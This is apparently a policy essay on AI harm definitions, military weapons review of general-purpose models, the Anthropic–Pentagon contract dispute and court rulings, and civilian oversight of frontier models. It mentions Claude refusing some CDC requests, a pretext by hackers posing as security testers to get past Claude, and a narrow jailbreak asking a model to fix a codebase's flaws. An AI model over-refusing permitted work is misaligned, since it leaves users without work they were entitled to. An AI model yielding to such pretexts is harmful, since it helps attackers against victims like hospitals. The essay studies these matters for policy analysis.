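The OECD definition of an AI incident covers harm whether or not anyone intended it. An incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes "use," it covers harm that a user wanted. If such harm was plausible but did not happen, the event is a "hazard." Perset and colleagues record the user's part separately, in a required question about how the AI system relates to the incident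 and an optional one about wrongful use, so an investigator can count the harm before asking about intention.

The EU AI Act comes close to this. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to similar kinds of harm, with higher thresholds such as death or serious harm to health. The definition does not require the harm to be unintended. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

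The three definitions give different results for the four cases. For the US draft, the table assumes that the system belongs to DoD.

| Case | US draft, Section 1501 | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose that seriously injures a child | Incident | Incident | Serious incident |
| Attack software that shuts down a hospital | Depends on whose intention counts and on the guardrails | Incident | Probably a serious incident, if patients are badly hurt |
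| A state's model that cuts an enemy's power as planned | Not an incident | Incident, if read literally | Outside the Act if the model is exclusively military |
| A breach like the one at Medicare | Incident, if the guardrails forbade it | Probably a hazard | Probably not, because the harm was slight |

Because the OECD approach ignores intention, a lawful attack on a power station using the state's model would go into the same database as a hospital's software failure. This is a minor drawback for a civilian system. The US draft excludes successful attacks, but it may also exclude an insider's deliberate abuse.

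Gillibrand's bill avoids part of the problem by making some incidents reportable even if they cause no harm. These include "unauthorized autonomous action" and a materially increased ability to carry out cyberattacks, if the developer had not already told DoD about them. The first would cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The second would let officials learn that a model can write attack software before anyone asks it to.

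None of these US proposals had become law by the fall of 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A provision from a subcommittee draft can change or disappear at any of these stages. Another Senate bill from October would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

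### The case for a wider system safety

Some safety experts would solve the problem by changing what engineers count as harm. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It starts with the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, leaked data or a failed mission. Analysts then work out which states of the system could lead to each loss, who or what controls the system, which control actions would be unsafe, and why a controller might take them.

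If the analysis is applied to attack software, the unacceptable loss might be that a hospital cannot treat its patients. The dangerous state is that a person with no right to test the hospital's computers has a working attack program. The unsafe action is the model's answer to that person, and one likely reason for it is that the model cannot check the person's claim to be a hired security tester. The analysis finds the problem even though no component has broken down, which fits Leveson's lesson, listed by Green, that reliable software is not necessarily safe.

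Khlaaf applies similar reasoning to AI and criticizes developers who equate safety with alignment, the match between a system's goals and behavior and human values. In Khlaaf's view, a system that does what people want has met a requirement but may still be unsafe. For instance, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would make other road users brake, speed up or swerve too sharply. A car that forced its way across would meet the first requirement but endanger everyone around it. On this account, safety must cover harm that arises "due to the intent itself."

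Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, but with a broader definition of a hazard. The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event, and Khlaaf changes this to a condition that can result in harm or undesirable effects, planned or not. The new definition removes the exclusion that lets weapon engineers ignore the deaths of a mortar team. Khlaaf also accepts that a security threat can be a type of hazard, so the analysis includes malicious users.

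The method has practical limits, some of which Khlaaf acknowledges. It is hard to decide how much risk from a model is tolerable, and nobody can reliably estimate how often it will fail, because its designers determine how it learns but not what it learns. Deliberate misuse makes the estimate harder because a criminal may respond to a safeguard by looking for a new way around it, a problem engineers don't face when they fix a fault in a propellant charge. An assessment of each intended use could also miss misuse entirely unless the assessors deliberately include it.

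Engineers cannot decide which purposes are legitimate. The same program can test a bank's defenses or rob the bank, depending on whether the bank agreed. For a weapon, asking the stakeholders does not settle the question, because an enemy mortar team objects to being killed. Someone has to make the legal and political decision that the team's objection does not count.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is closer to traditional practice. It defines assurance as grounds for confidence that a system, within its defined scope, "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks." Engineers start from the purpose and look for risks around it. If the purpose is to attack a power station, good assurance makes the attack more likely to succeed.

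The reply is right about permission, but it does not justify engineers leaving intended harm unmeasured. AI engineers could measure the harm from misuse and let others decide how much is acceptable, as developers of non-lethal weapons already do with injuries. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for attack software, and 950 are security testers while 50 are criminals. Refusing everyone stops all 50 criminals but turns away all 950 testers. An identity check that stops 80 percent of the criminals and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the testers lets 10 criminals through and turns away 95 testers.

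Engineers can produce these figures, but the choice between the two policies depends on how much harm ten criminals could do and how much the testers' work protects other people. If a company makes that choice alone, it also decides whose losses to count, and the hospital's patients may have no say.

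## General-purpose AI models bought by militaries

When a military buys a general-purpose AI model, the developer no longer has to judge harmful uses alone, because the buyer has its own lawyers, commanders and safety engineers. However, the lawyers who review weapons may never examine the model, because US definitions limit weapons to things intended to injure people or destroy property, and a language model has no such purpose. A headquarters could use the same model to draft supply orders and to sort reports on enemy positions.

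### Whether weapons review covers the model

Buchan distinguishes two kinds of military AI. Decision-making systems choose an action and carry it out without further human input. Decision-support systems collect information, identify possible targets or propose plans, but people make the choice. A general-purpose model could serve as either, depending on what the military connects it to.

If a military connects a general-purpose AI model directly to a weapon, a legal review is hard to avoid. Buchan considers software part of a weapon system when it is critical to enabling an attack. Israel's air defense system, Iron Dome, for example, identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area and decides whether to intercept it. Buchan counts all of Iron Dome as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the process between finding the target and firing at it. A language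 model that did this work would probably need a legal review even in the United States, and the US directive on autonomous weapons could also apply.

More often, the model's output goes to a person, who controls the weapon. Article 36 may still apply, because it covers new "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Lawyers once treated the two words as synonyms. Many now define means as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it.

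Buchan applies this definition to Israeli systems described by +972 Magazine, The Guardian and Human Rights Watch. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Gospel does similar work for buildings and other structures. Analysts reportedly check the suggestions, and more senior intelligence officers choose the targets. Israel often pairs Lavender with a third system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes.

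Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare because they help forces find what to attack, even though people make the final decisions. On this view, software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate is not a means of warfare. This distinction is easier to apply to Gospel, which has one purpose, than to a language model that might summarize both a road survey and a list of suspected ammunition stores for the same officer.

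Klaudia Klonowska reached a similar result by different reasoning in a 2020 article. According to Buchan's summary, Klonowska implied that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but concluded that the key point is that they are at least methods of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. A practice must be general to count as a method, so one crew's actions on a single day would not qualify.

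An advantage of Klonowska's approach is that the lawyer would have to look at the people as well as the software. If a targeting program makes 100 suggestions and 10 are wrong, analysts who spend an hour on each suggestion might catch eight of the errors, while analysts who spend a minute on each might catch two. The commander would then receive two wrong targets in the first case and eight in the second, from the same program.

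### The case for a narrower review

The United States takes the main contrary view. Its Department of Defense requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so a program like Gospel could enter US service without a weapons review unless a lawyer decided that it was part of a weapon system.

Good arguments support this narrower rule. Commanders plan attacks with telephones, spreadsheets and weather forecasts, so a duty to review every tool that affects targeting would overwhelm a small legal office. A decision-support system also causes no harm until a commander orders an attack, and the commander must apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to that order.

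The second argument assumes that the commander can check what the software suggests. A commander can watch a barn through a drone's camera, but will find it much harder to learn why a program marked one man among thousands as a likely fighter. If the program makes the same mistake about many people, a review before its first use may be the best chance to discover it. Buchan's position is therefore more convincing for software that proposes targets than for software that only displays information.

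A US service could have its lawyers review targeting software without changing its definition of a weapon. Air Force lawyers already review some cyber programs that the service does not class as weapons.

McKee and Colclough suggested that the general duty to respect the law of war might oblige even states outside Additional Protocol I to assess new weapons. Buchan is more definite that the duty requires this, including for new means and methods of warfare. This duty would be narrower than the protocol's Article 36 because it would apply only before forces use the weapon and cover only the law of war. The argument matters for Lavender and Gospel because Israel never joined the protocol. In 2016 Israel called legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary duty.

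### What a reviewer needs to know about the model

Even a lawyer with clear authority to review a general-purpose model would find it difficult in practice, because the seller can describe only what the model can do. How it is used depends on what military staff later type into it.

Suppose an army buys a model to summarize vehicle maintenance records. Two months later, a lieutenant gives it 300 informants' reports and asks which farm buildings are most likely to hold ammunition. The model now does roughly the same work as Gospel, though nobody has altered the software. The lieutenant might not think to consult a lawyer about a question typed into an office program.

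A military could organize the reviews in three ways:

| What the lawyer reviews | What the review can settle | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model, before purchase | Whether the developer's tests and explanations are good enough to rely on | How often the model picks the wrong farm building |
| Each application | Whether staff may use the model to rank buildings, and how they must check the results | Uses that nobody reports |
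| Each change of use | Whether an office tool has become a targeting tool | Changes that nobody notices |

Reviewing the model alone would take the least work, but it would be like reviewing explosives in general instead of the M795. The lawyer could conclude little more than that some uses are lawful and others are not. A review of each application would give the lawyer something close to a concept of employment. Britain's published policy, which Buchan quotes, goes further and requires another review after any change in a system's use or capability. Under that rule, the lieutenant's question could trigger a new review if the model were subject to review.

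New versions of a general-purpose model make review harder. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a deployed model of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's general-purpose model, does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model to replace it, which could alter the results in every application at once. If an army had 40 applications and replaced the model three times a year, reviewing every application each time would take 120 reviews a year. If only five applications fed into targeting, reviewing just those would take 15.

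The best compromise is probably to review the applications that feed into targeting, repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and consult the lawyer again if the results get worse or the staff find a new use. Much of this testing already happens, since DoD and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before the department approves it, partly by giving it prompts that imitate real work. A lawyer could ask these evaluators to include the lieutenant's question.

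### The dispute over any lawful use

Meanwhile, Anthropic and DoD were arguing about a different kind of limit on a model's use, one set by contract. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 DoD began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The usage policy for DoD's work was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. By January 2026 it permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not see the department's prompts. It had to rely on the department's promise to observe them, much as the United States relies on foreign buyers' promises about where they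 will use cluster munitions.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of Defense (DoD) began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a DoD platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let DoD and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every DoD contract for AI services.

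Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable." He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

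Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving DoD and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March DoD issued formal designations under two laws and told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

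Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designations rested on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) carefully separates in its appeal brief. The statutes define the risk differently:

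| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Among other things, manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
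| Decision | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and stretched the statute to cover a company that was not a saboteur. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could enter and alter a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, which Lin found hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential or Michael's email of 4 March. She noted that DoD was free to choose another supplier.

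The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during a war.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the September opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 act covers manipulation with good motives as well as bad ones. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each version, so a future version might fail to do something DoD needs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the act covers deliberate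 deception, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. They differ more sharply over motive. Lin found that Anthropic was punished because of its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that the company was excluded because it refused a contract term.

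On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until a court decides otherwise, Claude remains excluded from DoD's supply chain. Lin's ruling blocked the wider measures, including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

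### The department's case

DoD's most persuasive argument is that the military, within the law, should decide how to use what it buys, rather than the supplier. The company that makes the M795 artillery shell does not choose which targets the Army may fire it at. Congress writes the law, and officers who break it can go to prison. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and Michael objected to terms that would restrict the department more than the law does.

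Rules of engagement differ from a supplier's terms in who controls them, although Anthropic might answer that both are stricter than the law. The headquarters that writes rules of engagement answers to an elected president. That headquarters cannot change a supplier's terms on its own, and voters cannot remove the supplier's chief executive.

The department also fears delay. According to Michael's statement for the lawsuit, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that DoD would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The concern is still reasonable, because an exception that takes hours to obtain would be useless in many attacks, such as when a mortar team is about to fire.

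The distrust grew further when, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

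Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a deployed model, so a remote shutdown is unlikely. A refusal caused by training is more plausible. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing might reveal such refusals before an operation, but testers cannot try every request a commander may make.

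Every supplier's model carries the risk of unpredictable behavior. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is the problem, a supplier's promise to allow all lawful uses would not solve it, because a model can fail at a task that its contract permits.

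In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends DoD's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the supplier of a critical system keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help DoD move to another supplier, so both sides accepted that they could part. They disagreed about whether Anthropic could remain a supplier while keeping its limits on use, and about what the government could do to it for refusing to drop them.

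### The company's case

Anthropic argued that a use can be lawful merely because nobody foresaw it when the law was written. The main example in Amodei's emails was surveillance. If a government analyst needed an hour to compile one person's public posts and other legally available records, compiling files on 300 million people would take 150,000 analysts a year, each working 2,000 hours. Few legislators would have seen a need to forbid something so impractical, but AI could do most of the work.

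Anthropic's limits bound only the customers who agreed to them, and DoD could buy other models. The objection that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and that a company has no mandate to do so, is therefore weaker here than it would be against a company that tried to bind everyone. DoD also granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force, so it apparently did not regard the limits as a danger at the time.

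In an email of 15 January, Amodei also argued that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," not from second-guessing the military. Armies accept this kind of advice about ordinary weapons. Nobody would accuse a manufacturer of seizing a veto over operations for warning that a shell might burst in the gun above a certain temperature.

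A manufacturer can usually support a weapon's temperature limit with a test that the Army can repeat. Anthropic concluded that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, but the public record contains no error rate to show how far it fell short. DoD also tests the models itself and may know more than Anthropic about combat conditions. Anthropic's knowledge gives the department good reason to listen to the company, but less reason to let it make the final decision.

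### Limits on malfunction and limits on purpose

Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds for each limit, but in different proportions:

| Limit | Concern about malfunction | Objection to the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Claude could not carry it out reliably, and a mistake could be grave | In a January essay, Amodei also called for red lines on autonomous weapons to prevent abuses by democratic governments |
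| Mass surveillance of Americans | Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended | The company considers it a violation of fundamental rights |

One way to separate the two is to suppose the model worked perfectly. The company's main stated reason for its limit on autonomous warfare would disappear, but its objection to mass surveillance would become more serious, because the model would make surveillance more effective.

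The limit on autonomous warfare therefore mostly concerns the kind of risk that weapon safety engineers and testers handle. In the US system, a manufacturer's warning does not decide whether such a risk is acceptable. DoD could overrule Anthropic about reliability if it had the evidence and a named official accepted the risk. The directive on autonomous weapons already requires reliability tests, but a contract that permits any lawful use does not require them for a model that only advises on targets.

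The limit on surveillance mostly concerns harm that a user would intend. A military does not normally ask its suppliers to judge such harm, and a supplier that objects can decline to sell. But the military's system for judging intended harm deals with enemies and foreign civilians in war. A weapons reviewer or an artillery commander has no reason to consider the privacy of Americans at home. Other laws would have to protect that privacy, and Anthropic complained that those laws are out of date.

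### Terms for other developers

The California judgment contains little about what other developers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order called for the same provision in every AI contract, so new suppliers have presumably agreed to it.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He was writing about a rival's deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, so the memo is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works. The court docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity.

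### Who decides what is lawful

A contract that permits any lawful use depends on someone deciding which uses are lawful. For the M795 shell, a lawyer does part of that work before the Army fields it. If US rules do not treat a language model as a weapon, there may be no such review, which would leave the decision to the staff officer who types the request, the commander who relies on the answer and any legal adviser they consult. DoD could reasonably reply that these people already apply the law to every attack, but without a review they would lack the evidence about errors that a reviewer could have demanded.

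The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have had little effect on the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the department was mainly defending the principle that it should decide how to use the model. A later secretary could change the department's plans without asking anyone outside it.

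A statute would be harder to change, and it would come from the legislators, who DoD says should set the limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that in June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would address one of the two uses that Anthropic refused to permit and leave the other, surveillance, to other laws.

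## Who answers for harm from AI models used by the public

A commander can discipline Pentagon staff who misuse an AI model, and a court-martial can try them, but a member of the public who uses a chatbot has no commander. If that person asks for software to lock a hospital's files and the model writes it well, the output is harmful but is what the user intended. The company that made the model, government testers, regulators, police and courts all have some power over this kind of harm, but they act at different times and on different evidence.

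### Five tests from military practice

The approval of an artillery shell like the M795 suggests five questions to ask about each institution:

- **Does it act before release?** The Army accepts the safety risks and finishes the legal review before troops receive the shell.
- **Does it see the evidence?** The reviewing lawyer receives the plan for using the shell and, in some services, test data.
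- **Is it independent of the maker?** The lawyer does not work for the company that sells the shell, though the lawyer does work for the department that wants it.
- **Can it refuse?** An official who bought a weapon despite a negative legal opinion would break department policy.
- **Does it control the user?** The gun crew takes orders and can go to prison for disobeying them.

No single military office passes all five tests. For example, the lawyer does not command the gun crew, and the commander may never see the legal opinion. But a military as a whole can pass all five, because its offices belong to one organization and hand their work to each other.

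### What developers promise and forbid

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards before the release of any model that reaches the "High" level in one of them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets similar thresholds, and its 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

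Unlike weapon safety engineers, all three companies therefore measure some of the harm that a user would intend. They also publish usage rules that forbid customers from using the models for weapons or malicious software.

A framework can stop a release only if the company's own leaders apply it. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after receiving advice from an internal safety group. The 2025 version of its framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change. Competition makes it hard for a company to be cautious, but a safeguard that depends on rivals' behavior is weakest when several companies are rushing to release models.

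### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release if the developer agrees. Both are independent and can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hacking that no company has, but they cannot demand access to a model or block its release. In 2026 the White House ordered another voluntary program, in which the National Security Agency leads tests of models' hacking abilities (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

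Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Even if such an arrangement is voluntary, a developer may find the request hard to refuse when the government has just blocked a competitor's model.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act gives an outside body more authority. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The entries on weapons and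 cyberattacks mostly concern people who deliberately misuse a capable model.

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

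The Act does not require a license before release, so millions of people could be using the model while the AI Office is still reading the developer's report.

### State laws that rely on disclosure

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly describes the law's approach as "very light-touch," relying on transparency to ensure safety. Developers that use enough computing power and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each model they release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a model.

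This turns a company's promise into a legal duty, although the company still chooses what to promise. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complied by publishing a bare, general framework. Anthropic supported the bill because it required disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier proposal. Technical mandates can become outdated quickly, but a state that collects only documents depends on developers to write informative ones.

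California's definition of catastrophic risk also treats kinds of misuse differently. It includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't cover a criminal who directs a model step by step as it writes software to attack a hospital.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same disclosure rules. It gives the state's financial regulator some power to write more detailed rules, though Bullock doubts the agency could regulate California software companies very closely. Illinois has gone further and will require outside audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to deal with unless someone sets standards for them.

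### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's new model in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests, that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected organizations access for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing. The software company WaveSpeed lists Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the founding participants.

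The evidence for the restriction came mostly from Anthropic's own tests. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. In an outside check, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete the institute's full simulation of taking over a network, according to WaveSpeed.

Mythos Preview also resisted misuse better than earlier models, so it was the safer product by a simple count of failures. But expected harm also depends on how severe each failure is. If a new model complies with criminals' requests half as often, but each success does five times as much damage, the expected harm is two and a half times as high. Anthropic made a similar point about the model's own misbehavior, which was rarer than before but potentially more serious.

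Anthropic said its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements," referring to its safety framework, according to a discussion under the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. Some readers took this to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter answered that Anthropic may have seen a specific threat rather than the more general danger the policy was meant to catch. On either reading, the company's executives used their own judgment to hold the model back, and different executives could have released it.

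On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the system card, Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Those partners are the nearest civilian equivalent of a gun crew on a roster, because Anthropic knows who they are and can cut them off. It knew much less about Fable's public users, so it relied on refusals and monitoring.

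Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both forms for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could comply only by disabling both forms for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives its account of the evidence on both sides. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's institute, private organizations and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks that got through.

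According to Anthropic, the government described only a narrow trick, and only verbally. A user would ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in a demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

This is difficult partly because defenders make the same request every day, and attackers can also use a list of repairs to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem small, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified.

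Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes an official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order is not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the order was probably based on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce often does this for computer chips bound for China, but it had never issued such a broad order for an AI model.

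The restriction lasted 18 days. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Anthropic had added safeguards against cyber misuse. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Engineers would need a much more exact definition of that standard to test a model against it.

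| Decision | Who decided | Evidence | Who could have overruled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: keep Mythos Preview from the public | Anthropic | Its own tests and those of Britain's institute | No regulator had clear authority to order a release |
| 9 June: release Fable 5 with safeguards | Anthropic | Thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards | Commerce, as it showed three days later |
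| 12 June: suspend foreign access | Commerce | Unpublished; a narrow jailbreak, according to Anthropic | The president, or a court with difficulty |
| 30 June: restore access | Commerce | New safeguards, after talks with the company | The president |

A court would have had difficulty reviewing the order because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Bullock objects that Commerce had to improvise with a law written for other purposes, and that Anthropic had no fair process for contesting the order. He takes no side on whether the order was wise.

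### Catching the user afterward

Once a model is public, the developer is usually the first to see misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign had about 30 targets. The hackers had told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. Anthropic closed their accounts and warned the victims.

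A developer can close a user's account quickly and without going to court. But the banned user can open another account or switch to a model with published weights, which runs on the user's own computer and leaves the developer no account to close.

Criminal law deals most directly with a user's purpose. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization, whether the attacker wrote the software or a model did. Prosecutors can obtain the user's conversations with the model, which may be unusually clear evidence of intent. But they must find the user first, and a foreign government may shelter people who attack hospitals abroad.

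The developer is unlikely to share the user's criminal liability. An accomplice generally has to intend to help with the crime, and a company that forbids attacks and tries to block them has no such intent. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that knowingly sold a model to criminals to use in attacks.

### When a working product is still defective

A hospital harmed by attack software written with an AI model may sue the model's developer if it cannot find the attacker. Under American product liability law, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. A model that writes good attack software has no manufacturing error, and a warning would not discourage a criminal. The hospital would have to show that the design was defective, usually by showing that the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer one. This argument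 is stronger against AI developers than against car manufacturers, because AI developers can make a model refuse many criminal requests.

Negligence law asks a related question, which the judge Learned Hand put into a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

Suppose an identity check costs a developer $5 million a year and would prevent eight attacks, each causing $2 million of damage. A court could call the developer careless for not having the check, since it would prevent $16 million of damage. If seven of the eight attackers would have used another model instead, the check would prevent only $2 million of damage, and the developer would have a good defense.

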